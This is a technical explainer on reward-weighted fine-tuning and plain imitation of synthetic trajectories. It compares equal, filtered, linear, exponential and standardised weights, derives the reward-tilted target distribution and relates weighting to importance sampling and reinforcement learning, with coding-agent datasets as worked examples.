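# Reward-weighted fine-tuning and plain imitation of synthetic trajectories

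## What are plain imitation and reward-weighted fine-tuning?

Reward-weighted fine-tuning trains a language model on outputs written by a model, using a score for each output to set how much it counts. Plain imitation is the same training without the scores, so every output counts equally. Developers use both methods to pass skills from a large model to a smaller one, and to improve a model by training it on its own earlier attempts.

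The teacher is the model that writes the outputs, and the student is the model being trained. The teacher can be a stronger model or an earlier copy of the student. A trajectory is one complete record of a model's output on a task, such as a chain of reasoning with its answer, or a conversation. For a coding agent, *SERA* (2026) defines a trajectory as the sequence of actions, observations and reasoning from receiving the problem to submitting a solution.

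Coding agents are a concrete example. The agent receives a description of a bug in a software repository, then opens files, edits them, runs commands, reads the results and submits a patch. The program that gives the model these tools is called a scaffold or harness. Automatic tests then run on the patched code, and the run gets a reward of 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail. Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview*, an open dataset of such runs, contains 258,000 trajectories on 51,000 tasks. Of these trajectories, 155,000 passed and 103,000 failed. The teacher was Qwen3-Coder-480B, according to *SWE-Critix* (2026), which reuses the data, and one of the students was the much smaller Qwen-3 32B. Anyone who trains on this dataset has to decide what to do with the failures and whether to weight all the passes equally.

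A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. These probabilities define the model's policy, a distribution over everything it might write for a given prompt. The probability of a whole trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Agent trajectories are long (about 21,000 tokens on average in *Orchard* (2026), another coding dataset), and a product of that many fractions is too small to compute with. Training therefore uses the log-likelihood, which is the sum of the logarithms of the token probabilities. A token with probability 0.99 under the student adds −0.01 to the sum, and a token with probability 0.01 adds −4.6. Most of the loss therefore comes from the teacher's tokens to which the student gives low probability.

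An agent's trajectory also contains text that no model wrote, such as file contents and error messages. *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues, 2025) shows why the loss can skip this text. Its trajectories are conversations in which a model asks clarifying questions and a user replies. The probability of a reply, given the conversation so far, does not depend on the student's parameters, so it adds only a constant to the objective. The rest of the objective is a sum over the model's own actions.

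### One loss, five weights

All the practices below minimise the same quantity:

L = − Σᵢ wᵢ log π(τᵢ | xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a prompt, τᵢ is a trajectory that the teacher produced for it, π is the student's policy and wᵢ is the weight. A weight of 2 has the same effect on the loss as including the trajectory twice, and a weight of 0 has the same effect as leaving it out. When no weight is negative, minimising the loss moves the student towards the teacher's distribution, reweighted to make trajectories with larger weights more likely.

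Suppose the teacher tries to fix the same bug four times, and the reward R is the share of tests that pass. The four attempts score 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

| Practice | Weight | R = 1 | R = 0.75 | R = 0.25 | R = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (plain imitation) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Filtered (all tests must pass) | 1 or 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear | R | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Exponential, β = 0.5 | exp(R/β) | 7.39 | 4.48 | 1.65 | 1 |
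| Standardised | (R − mean) / standard deviation | 1.26 | 0.63 | −0.63 | −1.26 |

Equal weighting is the standard maximum likelihood estimator for the distribution that produced the data, as *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out before proposing an alternative. Giving every trajectory a weight of 1 is therefore right if the developer wants to reproduce the teacher's behaviour, including its failures.

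Filtering, often called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, keeps the trajectories that pass a test and imitates them equally. Mathematically it is a choice of weight, though people tend to think of it as data cleaning before training. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) shows that when the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, the reward-weighted objective reduces to ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the filtered set, up to a constant factor. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) also describes removing failures as a form of reward-weighted fine-tuning.

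The threshold in a filter is arbitrary when the reward has more than two values. In the example, the filter discards both the run that passed three quarters of the tests and the run that passed none. Mukherjee and colleagues object that filtering reduces a graded reward to a yes or no. Their method, ReFit, uses the reward itself as the weight. Qin and Springenberg offer a halfway option that sets several thresholds and adds a copy of the trajectory for each one it clears, so the weight rises in steps.

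A weakness of linear weights is that they depend on where the reward scale starts. On a scale from 0 to 1, a run scored 0 does not count at all. If the same judgements are given on a scale from 9 to 10, the best run counts at most 11% more than the worst, and the training is close to plain imitation.

Exponential weights do not have this problem, because adding a constant to every reward multiplies every weight by the same factor and leaves their ratios unchanged. The temperature β controls how strongly the weights favor high rewards. At β = 0.5, the perfect run in the example counts about seven times as much as the run that failed everything. At β = 0.1, it counts about 22,000 times as much, and twelve times as much as the run that passed three quarters of the tests. Lowering β further brings the scheme closer to keeping only the best run, while a very large β makes all the weights nearly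 equal. Whatever the value of β, a failed run keeps some weight, so the student still imitates it a little. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019), a reinforcement learning method tested on simulated bodies, weights single actions in this way. It first subtracts a baseline, the return expected from the agent's current situation, so an action earns a large weight when it does better than expected. It also caps the weights, because occasional very large ones make the gradients explode.

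Standardised weights compare each run with the other runs on the same prompt. SWiFt, also from Mukherjee and colleagues, subtracts the prompt's mean reward from each run's reward and divides by the prompt's standard deviation. Success on a hard task therefore counts for more. With rewards of 0 and 1, a pass gets a weight of 3 on a task that the teacher solves one time in ten, and 1/3 on a task that it solves nine times in ten. Runs below the prompt's mean get negative weights, which push the student away from them. If every run on a prompt earns the same reward, the standard deviation is zero and there are no differences to compare.

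Real projects do not always fit one row of the table. *DiscoveryRSI* (2026), a paper on training models to find promising scientific hypotheses, weights each of 2,397 trajectories using scientific assessments and documented contributions, and fixes these weights before training starts. It also sets the direct loss to zero for failed actions and unsupported steps within each trajectory, so the model is not directly trained to reproduce them.

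### Where the rewards come from

The reward for code usually comes from running tests. For mathematics and question answering, it usually comes from comparing the final answer with a known correct one. Both checks are easy to run, and both normally return only 0 or 1. With such a reward, linear weighting is the same as filtering, so the two methods differ only when the reward can take intermediate values.

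Graded scores tend to come from models. Developers can train a learned reward model on human judgements or past outcomes to predict how good an output is. *SWE-Critix*, for example, trains a verifier on the passes and failures in CoderForge to assess coding runs. Developers can also give a general-purpose model grading instructions and use it as a judge. Mukherjee and colleagues got their rewards from GPT-4o this way and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1.

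The choice of weight matters more with synthetic data. A dataset of human demonstrations typically has one answer per question and no score, so there is little to weight. A teacher model can attempt the same task many times, and the system that runs the attempts can score each one. CoderForge has about five runs per task, and 40% of the runs failed. *SWE-Master* (2026) collected between 3 and 12 runs per software issue from two teachers, MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6, to measure how hard each issue was, and then filtered the results.

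Discarding failed trajectories also wastes the time and compute used to produce them, which is a substantial loss when a run takes hours. *Orchard* keeps 74,600 trajectories that solved their task and 32,500 that did not, but uses only the stretches of the failed ones in which the run was making progress.

### From robot arms to language models

The idea is older than language models. In 1989 Geoffrey Hinton proposed the relative payoff procedure, a learning rule that does not follow a gradient. Dayan and Hinton (1997), in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, gave conditions under which the rule is certain to raise the average reward, even when it changes the parameters by large amounts. Their proof maps the rule onto expectation-maximization, a two-step statistical procedure from 1977. In the reinforcement learning version, the first step weights samples of behaviour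 by their reward, and the second fits a new policy to the weighted samples by maximum likelihood, which means minimizing the weighted loss above.

*Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control* (Peters and Schaal, 2007) applied this to finding joint commands that move a robot's hand along a desired path with little effort. The weights must be positive, but the rewards had no lower limit, so Peters and Schaal passed each reward through an exponential function, divided the results by their sum, and used them as weights in an ordinary regression. A simulated arm with three joints learned to trace a figure of eight after about two hours of training, with commands almost identical to the theoretical optimum. An arm with seven joints needed about six hours and followed the path nearly as well, but its commands were further from the optimum.

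Peters and Schaal assumed that a transformation of this kind leaves the best policy unchanged. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, showed that this is false in general. For example, a guaranteed reward of 1 is better than a coin toss between 0 and 1.9, which averages 0.95. After an exponential transformation with β = 1, the guaranteed reward is worth 2.7 and the toss averages 3.8. Exponential weights can therefore favour gambles wherever luck affects the outcome. Štrupl and colleagues also proved that repeated rounds of sampling and weighted fitting reach the best policy if the rewards are positive and not transformed in this way, and the policy can take any form. A neural network does not strictly meet the last condition.

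The filtered version was the first to be used on language models. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J write out reasoning for questions with known answers, kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on it and repeated the loop with the improved model. They noted that the answer check acts as a reward of 0 or 1 that removes the gradient of every failed attempt. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, ran a similar loop on Google's larger PaLM 2 models and drew on Dayan and Hinton for the theory. In Singh and Co-Reyes's version, a developer picks a function that turns rewards into weights. A function that returns the reward unchanged gives linear weights, which amount to filtering when rewards are 0 or 1, and an exponential function gives Peters and Schaal's regression.

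### A recipe from 2026

In all these loops the teacher was an earlier version of the student. Researchers now often use a separate, stronger teacher and a single round of imitation, followed by reinforcement learning. In *Marathoner*, Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model this way to work on software tasks for hours at a time.

The tasks come from real changes to GitHub repositories. In each task, the agent starts from the code as it stood just before a change and has to make that change. The reward is 1 only if every test passes, including both the new tests that came with the change and the old ones that check existing functions. The imitation stage used 50,000 of these tasks and another 3,000 harder ones, each a chain of five ordinary tasks. The teacher, Kimi K3, worked through them in three harnesses so that the student would not come to depend on any one of them. Claude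 Code yielded 14,159 successful trajectories, Codex 13,583 and OpenClaw 13,078. The student, Qwen3.5-9B, trained for five epochs on all 40,820 trajectories, with equal weight for each.

If the teacher tried every task once in each harness, it made about 159,000 runs, and roughly a quarter passed the filter. Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for filtering. It guarantees that the student trains on correct work, and it removes broken tasks, since a task that the teacher solved must be solvable. As a side effect, weighting trajectories equally gives easier tasks more weight, because a task that the teacher solved in all three harnesses enters the training set at least three times and a task it never solved does not enter at all.

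The reinforcement learning stage that follows does use a graded reward. The student makes eight attempts at each task, a model judge can add a bonus of 0.5 for valuable work in the second half of a run, and the algorithm normalises the rewards. The finished model solves 77.5% of SWE-Bench Verified, a standard set of 500 software problems, against 43.8% for Qwen3.5-9B before training. This gain comes from the whole pipeline. The ablations test the chained tasks, the mix of harnesses and the late bonus, but none changes the weights in the imitation stage.

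## What behaviour does a weighted loss teach?

A weighted loss trains the student to behave like an altered teacher that produces heavily weighted trajectories more often. This teacher's distribution over trajectories is called the reward-tilted distribution. No model produces it, but a developer can calculate properties such as its average reward before training.

### From the loss to the target

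Take a single prompt and write μ(τ) for the probability that the teacher produces trajectory τ. With enough samples, the average loss per trajectory is

− Σ μ(τ) w(τ) log π(τ)

where the sum runs over everything the teacher might write. The products μ(τ) w(τ) do not add up to one, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing them by their total gives the reward-tilted distribution q:

q(τ) = μ(τ) w(τ) / Z, where Z = Σ μ(τ) w(τ)

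Z is simply the teacher's average weight. Putting q into the loss gives

loss = − Z Σ q(τ) log π(τ) = Z × KL(q‖π) + Z × H(q)

KL(q‖π) is the KL divergence from q to the student, the sum of q(τ) log [q(τ)/π(τ)]. It measures how far the student is from q and is zero only when the student matches q exactly. H(q) is the entropy of q, a measure of how spread out it is. Neither Z nor H(q) depends on the student, so training can lower the loss only by bringing the student closer to q. The weights must not be negative, because q would then contain negative probabilities.

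When all the weights are equal, as in plain imitation, q is the teacher's own distribution.

Ghosh, Machado and Le Roux (2020), in *An operator view of policy gradient methods*, proved the result for linear weights. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF in an SFT Way*, work in the opposite direction, deriving the weighted loss from the distribution they want a language model to have, which is the original model's distribution multiplied by exp(R/β). That distribution also maximises a common reinforcement learning objective that rewards high scores and penalises distance from the original model.

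The derivation also holds when the weight measures something other than reward. *LARK* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) selects reasoning traces by an estimate of how quickly the student's loss will fall on them, so its target is tilted towards traces that are easy to learn from.

Training code can also introduce a weight that nobody chose. Yu and colleagues divide each trajectory's loss by its number of tokens, and so do Le Roux and colleagues. This gives each trajectory an extra weight of 1/length. Suppose half of a teacher's runs are 10,000 tokens long and half are 20,000. The short runs then make up two thirds of the target, and its average length falls from 15,000 tokens to about 13,300.

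With many prompts, each prompt has its own target. The total loss is the sum of the divergences, each multiplied by the average weight on its prompt. Under linear weights, a prompt on which the teacher averages 0.9 counts nine times as much as one on which it averages 0.1. As Štrupl and colleagues observe in their own setting, this weighting matters only if the model cannot match every target exactly, since it then makes its larger errors on the prompts with the lowest average weights.

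### One prompt, four trajectories

Suppose the teacher can respond to a prompt with four equally likely trajectories, whose rewards are 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. The table gives each trajectory's share of the target and the average reward of a student that matched the target perfectly.

| Weights | R = 0 | R = 0.2 | R = 0.6 | R = 1 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (plain imitation) | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0.45 |
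| Linear | 0% | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% | 0.78 |
| Filtered (0.6 or more) | 0% | 0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.80 |
| Exponential, β = 1 | 14.8% | 18.1% | 26.9% | 40.2% | 0.60 |
| Exponential, β = 0.2 | 0.6% | 1.6% | 11.7% | 86.2% | 0.93 |
| Linear, 9 added to every reward | 23.8% | 24.3% | 25.4% | 26.5% | 0.47 |
| Exponential, β = 1, 9 added to every reward | 14.8% | 18.1% | 26.9% | 40.2% | 0.60 |

The last two rows give the expected reward on the original scale.

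Filtering does slightly better than linear weighting here because it drops the run that scored 0.2. Exponential weighting can do better or worse than both, depending on the temperature.

Keeping only the best run for each prompt maximises the target's expected reward, at 1, but leaves the student a quarter of the data to learn from. The weights at β = 0.2 come close to this, with an effective sample size of little more than one trajectory per prompt.

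### How much better than the teacher is the target?

The expected reward of the target is E[wR]/E[w], where E stands for the average over the teacher's trajectories. With linear weights, w is R, and the formula becomes

E[R²] / E[R] = E[R] + Var(R) / E[R]

The gain over the teacher is therefore the variance of the rewards divided by their mean, as Ghosh and colleagues showed. In the example the variance is 0.1475 and the mean is 0.45, so the gain is 0.33. If all the rewards on a prompt are equal, the variance is zero and weighting gains nothing.

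When rewards are 0 or 1 and the teacher succeeds with probability p, the target always succeeds and the gain is 1 − p. The gain is largest on prompts the teacher rarely solves, provided it solves them at least once in the sample.

The gain also shrinks as training goes on. Suppose the student in the example matches the linear target exactly in each round and then becomes the teacher for the next. The first target has an expected reward of 0.78, the second 0.87 and the third 0.92. As the student improves, its rewards vary less. Ghosh and colleagues point out that a model that almost always does the same thing stops improving under this kind of training, even if what it does is bad.

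Variance in reward helps only if it comes from the model's choices. If a faulty test suite passes half the time whatever code the agent writes, the formula gives a target that always passes. But the passing runs were just lucky, and their actions are no different from those in the failing runs, so a student that copies them still passes half the time. Štrupl and colleagues account for this by analysing single actions. They show that linear weighting multiplies the probability of each action by its expected return divided by the average return in that situation. An improvement is certain only if some actions have higher expected returns than others.

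A similar formula covers any other property of a trajectory. Let T be 1 if a trajectory has some trait and 0 if it does not. Then

frequency of T in the target = frequency in the teacher + Cov(w, T) / E[w]

The covariance Cov(w, T) is positive when trajectories with the trait tend to have larger weights. Biologists use the same formula for natural selection, with the number of offspring in place of the weight. Ghosh and colleagues apply the formula with the reward as the trait. If the weight is always positive and rises with the reward, the covariance between them cannot be negative, so the target never has a lower expected reward than the teacher.

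Suppose that in the two best runs of the example, the agent reran the tests before submitting. Half of the teacher's runs have this trait, and its covariance with the linear weights is 0.175. Dividing that by the average weight of 0.45 gives 0.39, so the trait rises from 50% to 89% in the target.

The formula reinforces traits that accompany success, whether or not they cause it. Suppose the agent wrote unusually long comments in the best run and in the worst run, and nowhere else. The comments evidently did not decide the result. Their frequency still rises from 50% to 56% under linear weights, and to 87% under exponential weights with β = 0.2, because the best run then supplies most of the target. Over thousands of prompts, such accidents should largely cancel out. But a trait that consistently earns reward will spread, even if the developer does not want it to.

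### Changing the scale of the rewards

Adding 9 to every reward cuts the gain from linear weighting from 0.33 to less than 0.02, because weighting by R + 9 instead of R adds nine times the plain imitation loss to the linear loss. In the example, the resulting target is a mixture of 5% linear target and 95% teacher.

*Efficient iterative policy optimization* (Le Roux, 2016) studies reward-weighted learning for online advertising, where a company can replace its bidding policy only every few hours and so must learn as much as possible from each batch of data. Linear weights require rewards of zero or more, so if the lowest reward in a batch is −9, the developer has to add 9 to every reward. Le Roux showed that adding a constant to the rewards is the same as adding a penalty, proportional to the constant, on the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one. One record with a very low reward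 can therefore slow learning from all the others.

Conversely, Le Roux and colleagues show that subtracting a constant from every reward pushes the student away from the teacher. A developer whose scores run from 9 to 10 can subtract 9 to recover the stronger linear target. Subtracting more than the lowest reward makes some weights negative, so the derivation above no longer holds.

A pull towards the data can be useful. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, study updates that already penalise distance from a reference model. They show that shifting the baseline (the number subtracted from each reward) by a constant can make training more cautious about behaviour that the data covers poorly. With the shift, their performance guarantee needs data that covers one good policy well, rather than data that covers every policy the student might adopt.

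With exponential weights, adding a constant to every reward does not change the target, but rescaling the rewards does. If a judge scores the four runs from 0 to 5 instead of from 0 to 1, and β stays at 1, the target changes from the β = 1 row of the table to the β = 0.2 row. The expected reward rises from 0.60 to 0.93 on the original scale. With linear weights, the same rescaling multiplies every weight by 5, so each run's share stays the same.

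Du and colleagues give the example of wanting training to distinguish a response with a reward of 100 from one with a reward of 99. Linear weights give the better response 1% more weight, while exponential weights with β = 1 give it 2.7 times as much. The right choice depends on whether one point is a large difference on that reward scale, and neither formula contains that information.

The usual remedy is to measure the rewards against their own spread. Lee, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Real-time Generative Model Predictive Control*, use the weight

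w = exp[(R − median) / (β × MAD)]

where MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a reward from the median. Subtracting the median has no effect on the shares, but it keeps the numbers manageable. Dividing by the MAD fixes the units. In the example the median is 0.4 and the MAD is 0.3, so β = 1 gives a target with an expected reward of 0.86, whatever constant the developer adds to the rewards or multiplies them by.

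Medians also resist outliers. Suppose a fault in the scoring program gives a fifth run a reward of −9. The standard deviation rises from 0.38 to 3.8, and exponential weights that divide by it become nearly equal for the other four runs. The MAD rises only from 0.3 to 0.4. The linear weights that Lee and colleagues use for comparison are less robust because they rescale the rewards so that the worst run gets 0 and the best gets 1. The faulty reward would push the weights of the other four runs up to between 0.9 and 1.

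Median scaling does not suit pass-or-fail rewards. In the CoderForge dataset, 60% of the runs passed, so the median reward is 1 and more than half of the runs have exactly that reward. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is therefore zero, and the formula divides by it. Median scaling works better with graded scores, such as those from a judge model.

### Linear and exponential weights in use

Linear and exponential weights are both common in reinforcement learning. According to *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (2021), the basic policy gradient method uses linear weights, multiplying each action's probability by its expected return. The MPO algorithm and advantage-weighted regression use exponential weights.

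Exponential and linear weights each have a theoretical argument in their favour. Exponential weights give the exact solution to the problem of earning a high reward while staying close to the teacher. Feng, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Generative Trajectory Policies*, call them the theoretically correct choice for this reason, though the argument only holds if that is the problem one wants to solve. For linear weights, Ghosh and colleagues proved that another round of training leaves the student unchanged if it is already the best model of its size. They know of no such result for exponential weights.

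They also tested weights that are sharper than linear. Their agent had to cross a small grid of four rooms from one corner to the opposite one. Raising the expected returns to a power above 1 before using them as weights made early learning faster, but training settled on a worse policy. Starting with a high power and gradually lowering it to 1 kept the speed and still reached the best policy.

Lee and colleagues compared linear and exponential weights on recorded movements of three simulated robots, with three datasets of different quality for each robot. Their model generates a whole trajectory at once, and the loss is a weighted squared distance between recorded and generated trajectories, so the derivation above applies only loosely. Across the nine datasets, the scores average 69.6 without weights, 71.8 with linear weights and 78.3 with exponential weights. (The averages printed in the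 paper are 66.9, 71.6 and 78.5, which do not quite match its own rows.)

The lead of exponential weights comes from two datasets. A walking robot scored 69.7 with exponential weights and 30.5 with linear weights, and a hopping robot scored 85.0 and 65.0. The two schemes are level over the remaining seven datasets. The hopping robot's result is doubtful because the paper prints the same score and margin of error, 85.0 ± 4.02, for another dataset, so one of the two may be a copying error. Lee and colleagues take the results as support for the theory behind exponential weights, but a lead that comes from one or two datasets is weak evidence.

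Developers often soften exponential weights. Feng and colleagues base each action's weight on how much better it is than expected, divided by the standard deviation, and treat every worse-than-expected action as if it were exactly as good as expected. This keeps training stable, but the worst actions then count as much as mediocre ones. Under this rule, with the mean reward as the expectation and no further scaling, the runs in the four-run example that scored 0 and 0.2 each keep 13% of the target. The expected reward is 0.69, compared with 0.80 without the truncation.

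Even so, the weights seem to have helped. On the same three simulated robots, Feng and colleagues' model scored 82.3 on average with plain imitation and 89.0 with the weights. On a set of mazes that a simulated ant has to cross, it scored 66.3 with plain imitation and 80.6 with the weights. They did not compare their exponential weights with linear ones, so the results don't show which work better.

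### Where the student falls short of the target

Weighting cannot add a trajectory that the teacher never produces, because zero probability times any weight is still zero. In principle a language model gives every possible text some probability, so the practical limit is which trajectories are sampled. If a teacher solves a bug once in a thousand attempts and the developer collects four, there is a 0.4% chance that they include a solution. When all four fail, linear weights and filtering remove the prompt from training. Exponential weights treat the four failures equally, and the student imitates them. The student may still learn to fix the bug by generalising from other prompts, but the data for this prompt contains no example of a fix.

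Lee and colleagues ran into this limit when they trained a planner for a mobile robot on recordings of pedestrians. They wanted the robot to stay at least a metre away from people, and gave larger weights to recordings in which the walker kept that distance. Few walkers had, so the team made more examples by shifting, rotating and smoothing the recorded paths. Even then, the planner came within 0.7 metres of someone in 20.6% of simulated scenes. A simple planner that started from a straight line and had learned nothing from the recordings came that close in 16.4%.

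The size of the student sets another limit. The divergence KL(q‖π) becomes very large if the student gives almost no probability to something common in the target. A student too small to reproduce the target therefore spreads its probability over all of it, and puts some of that probability on behaviour the target does not contain.

For example, suppose a bug has two correct fixes, A and B, and each requires matching edits in two files. The target contains only correct runs, half with fix A and half with fix B. Suppose also that the student is too limited to make its choice in the second file depend on its choice in the first. The loss is then lowest when the student chooses A half the time in each file, so half of its runs combine the two fixes and fail. If it always chose A, it would always succeed, but the loss would be infinite because fix B would have zero probability.

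Removing every run with fix B from the training set would raise the student's success rate from 50% to 100% without changing the target's expected reward. Ghosh and colleagues conclude more generally that a less ambitious target can be better if the student can match it. They also note that PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, measures the divergence in the opposite direction, from the student to the target. That favours a student that commits to one good option.

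For linear weights, Ghosh and colleagues proved that a student gets more reward than its teacher if it is closer to the target than the teacher. When a model trains on its own outputs, it starts out as the teacher, so any real progress towards the target increases its reward. A small student with a stronger teacher may start much further from the target than the teacher does. Its loss can fall throughout training without the student ever getting close enough for the guarantee to apply.

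## In what sense is weighting importance sampling or reinforcement learning?

An exponential weight is exactly an importance weight, and it trains the student towards the solution of a reinforcement learning problem. Linear weights and filtering have a looser connection to reinforcement learning. Training with them raises a lower bound on the student's expected reward, which is accurate only while the student still behaves like the teacher. The iw-SFT method tightens the bound by adding a second ratio to the weights, but computing that ratio requires knowing how likely the teacher was to write each trajectory.

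### Reusing another model's trajectories

Reinforcement learning aims to maximise E_π[R], the average reward of the trajectories that the student itself writes. In the basic policy gradient method, the student writes some trajectories. The algorithm then multiplies the gradient of each trajectory's log-probability by its reward and takes a small step in the resulting direction. Each step changes the student, so the student has to write new trajectories before the next one, which is very slow when a single run takes an hour.

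Importance sampling is a way to reuse samples from a different source. Suppose half the people in a poll are over 60, but only a quarter of the population is. Counting each older person's answer as half an answer, and each younger person's as one and a half, gives an estimate for the whole population. The weight is the share in the population divided by the share in the poll. For trajectories it is the student's probability divided by the teacher's:

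E_π[R] = E_μ[(π/μ) R]

The formula is exact as long as the teacher gives some probability to everything the student might do. With long texts, though, the ratio can become huge. Suppose the student gives every token of a 21,000-token run 1.001 times the probability that the teacher gives it. The ratio for the whole run is then about 1.3 billion, and a few such runs would outweigh all the others. Mukherjee and colleagues note that PPO and a related algorithm, GRPO, deal with this by clipping the ratio for each token. Their own method, ReFit, does not use the ratio.

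The methods differ in who writes the trajectories and in the factor that multiplies the gradient of log π(τ):

| Method | Who writes the trajectories | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | Student | R |
| Policy gradient with importance sampling | Teacher | (π/μ) R |
| Linear weighting, including filtering | Teacher | R |
| Exponential weighting | Teacher | exp(R/β) / Z |
| iw-SFT | Teacher | (recent copy of π / μ) R, clipped |

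Linear weighting is therefore the importance-sampled policy gradient without the ratio. If the student starts as a copy of the teacher, the ratio is 1 for every trajectory, so the first step of weighted fine-tuning is a policy gradient step. In later steps, the policy gradient gives a trajectory more weight as the student becomes more likely to write it, so good behaviour keeps reinforcing itself. Linear weighting instead keeps each trajectory's weight fixed, and the student settles at the fixed target described in the previous section.

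### Exponential weights as exact importance weights

*DRIFT* (Mu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact connection for a model that gets up to five attempts at a problem. If the model answers wrongly, it gets a fixed message that the answer was wrong and tries again. Reinforcement learning would need fresh conversations for every update. DRIFT instead collects the conversations once, from the starting model, and uses them for weighted fine-tuning.

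The starting point is the objective mentioned in the previous section, which rewards high scores and charges a price β for moving away from the model that wrote the data:

J(π) = E_π[R] − β KL(π‖μ)

Let π* be the teacher's distribution tilted by exponential weights, π* = μ exp(R/β) / Z. Writing out the divergence between the student and π* gives

β KL(π‖π*) = β KL(π‖μ) − E_π[R] + β log Z

The first two terms on the right are −J(π), so

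J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The term β log Z does not depend on the student, so maximising the objective is the same as minimising the divergence from π*. The best possible student is therefore π*.

Nobody can sample from π* directly, but importance sampling can approximate it by weighting the teacher's samples. Each sample's weight is π*/μ, which equals exp(R/β)/Z. The teacher's probability cancels, so the developer needs only the reward. In the four-run example from the previous section, with β = 0.2, Z is 43 and the best run gets a weight of 3.45, which is its share of the target (86.2%) divided by its share of the teacher's output (25%).

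Any set of non-negative weights is trivially a set of importance weights, because it turns the teacher's distribution into some reward-tilted distribution. Exponential weights are special because their target solves a problem people already wanted to solve, which is to maximize expected reward minus a penalty of β KL(π‖μ) for diverging from the teacher μ. The target of linear weights solves the same problem with log R in place of R and β = 1, since exp(log R) = R. On that scale, a run that scores 0 has a reward of negative infinity, and going from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as much as going from 0.5 to 1. The target of filtering is the distribution with the smallest KL(π‖μ) among those whose runs always pass the test.

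One condition for the exact result is that the divergence runs in the right direction. Reinforcement learning minimises KL(π‖π*), an average over the student's own trajectories, so it needs new samples at every step. Weighted fine-tuning minimises KL(π*‖π), an average over π* that can be estimated from a fixed dataset. Mu and colleagues prove that both divergences have the same minimum if the student can match π* exactly. They also prove that as the student approaches π*, the gap between the two divergences shrinks at least as fast as the cube of the student's distance from π*.

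When a student cannot match the target, weighted fine-tuning and reinforcement learning may rank its options in opposite orders. In the earlier example of a bug with two correct fixes, the divergence that weighted fine-tuning minimises is 0.69 for the student that mixes the fixes and often fails, and infinite for the one that always chooses fix A. Reinforcement learning uses the divergence in the other direction, which is infinite for the first student and 0.69 for the second.

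The result for students close to π* may not help much in practice. DRIFT uses β = 0.1. With that value, if the starting model solves a problem at the first attempt 10% of the time and otherwise fails, π* solves it more than 99.9% of the time, ignoring a penalty for repeated answers. The student starts far from π*, so the guarantee applies only if training brings it close.

The objective also penalises distance from the model that generated the data. In DRIFT that model is the starting student, as is usual in reinforcement learning for language models. If a separate, stronger teacher generates the data, the same weights solve a different problem, in which the student is penalised for every departure from the teacher. Some of these departures may be unavoidable because the student is too small to copy all of the teacher's behaviour.

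A third condition is that all the randomness in a conversation comes from the model, which holds for DRIFT because its feedback message is fixed. If a human user replied instead, conversations with helpful users would tend to score higher, and π* would contain more helpful users than the real world does, but training the student can't make helpful users more common. Mu and colleagues restrict their method to fixed feedback and a small number of attempts.

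Even within these limits, DRIFT departs from its own derivation. The exact objective would train the student to imitate every turn of a highly weighted conversation, including the wrong answers before the right one. DRIFT trains only on the final answer, with the earlier turns as context. Mu and colleagues describe this as an approximation, but it worked better than training on every turn when they compared the two on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The exact target was evidently not quite what they wanted, because π* still makes failed first attempts when a later attempt succeeds.

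### Linear weights and a lower bound

The link between linear weights and reinforcement learning rests on an elementary inequality. For any positive number u, u ≥ 1 + log u, with equality only at u = 1. Set u to the ratio π/μ, multiply both sides by the reward, which must not be negative, and average over the teacher's trajectories:

E_π[R] = E_μ[(π/μ) R] ≥ E_μ[R] + E_μ[R log π] − E_μ[R log μ]

The middle term on the right is the reward-weighted log-likelihood, and it is the only term there that depends on the student. Increasing it therefore raises a lower bound on the student's expected reward. Mukherjee and colleagues use this argument to justify ReFit, and Qin and Springenberg apply it to filtering, where R is 0 or 1.

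The lower bound can be very low because it replaces a ratio of 10 with 3.3, and the ratio of 1.3 billion in the example above with 22. Mukherjee and colleagues expect the bound to be loose in practice for this reason. With pass-or-fail rewards, a student that matches the filtered target always succeeds, so its true reward is 1. If the teacher succeeds with probability p, the bound guarantees only p(1 + log(1/p)). This is 0.995 for a teacher that succeeds 90% of the time, 0.85 for one that succeeds half the time, and 0.33 for one that succeeds 10% of the time. The guarantee is weakest on hard prompts, where filtering can raise the reward most.

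When the student is identical to the teacher, the last two terms cancel and the floor equals the teacher's reward. The student is therefore certain to earn more reward than the teacher if it gives the data a higher reward-weighted log-likelihood than the teacher does. Ghosh and colleagues state the same guarantee in terms of distance from the target. Checking whether a student meets this condition requires the teacher's log-probabilities, which a developer with only the teacher's text cannot compute.

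Mukherjee and colleagues draw the broader conclusion that a policy that improves the weighted likelihood also improves the reward. This is true if the student starts as a copy of the teacher and is compared with that starting point. It can fail for any other student, as an example from Qin and Springenberg helps to show.

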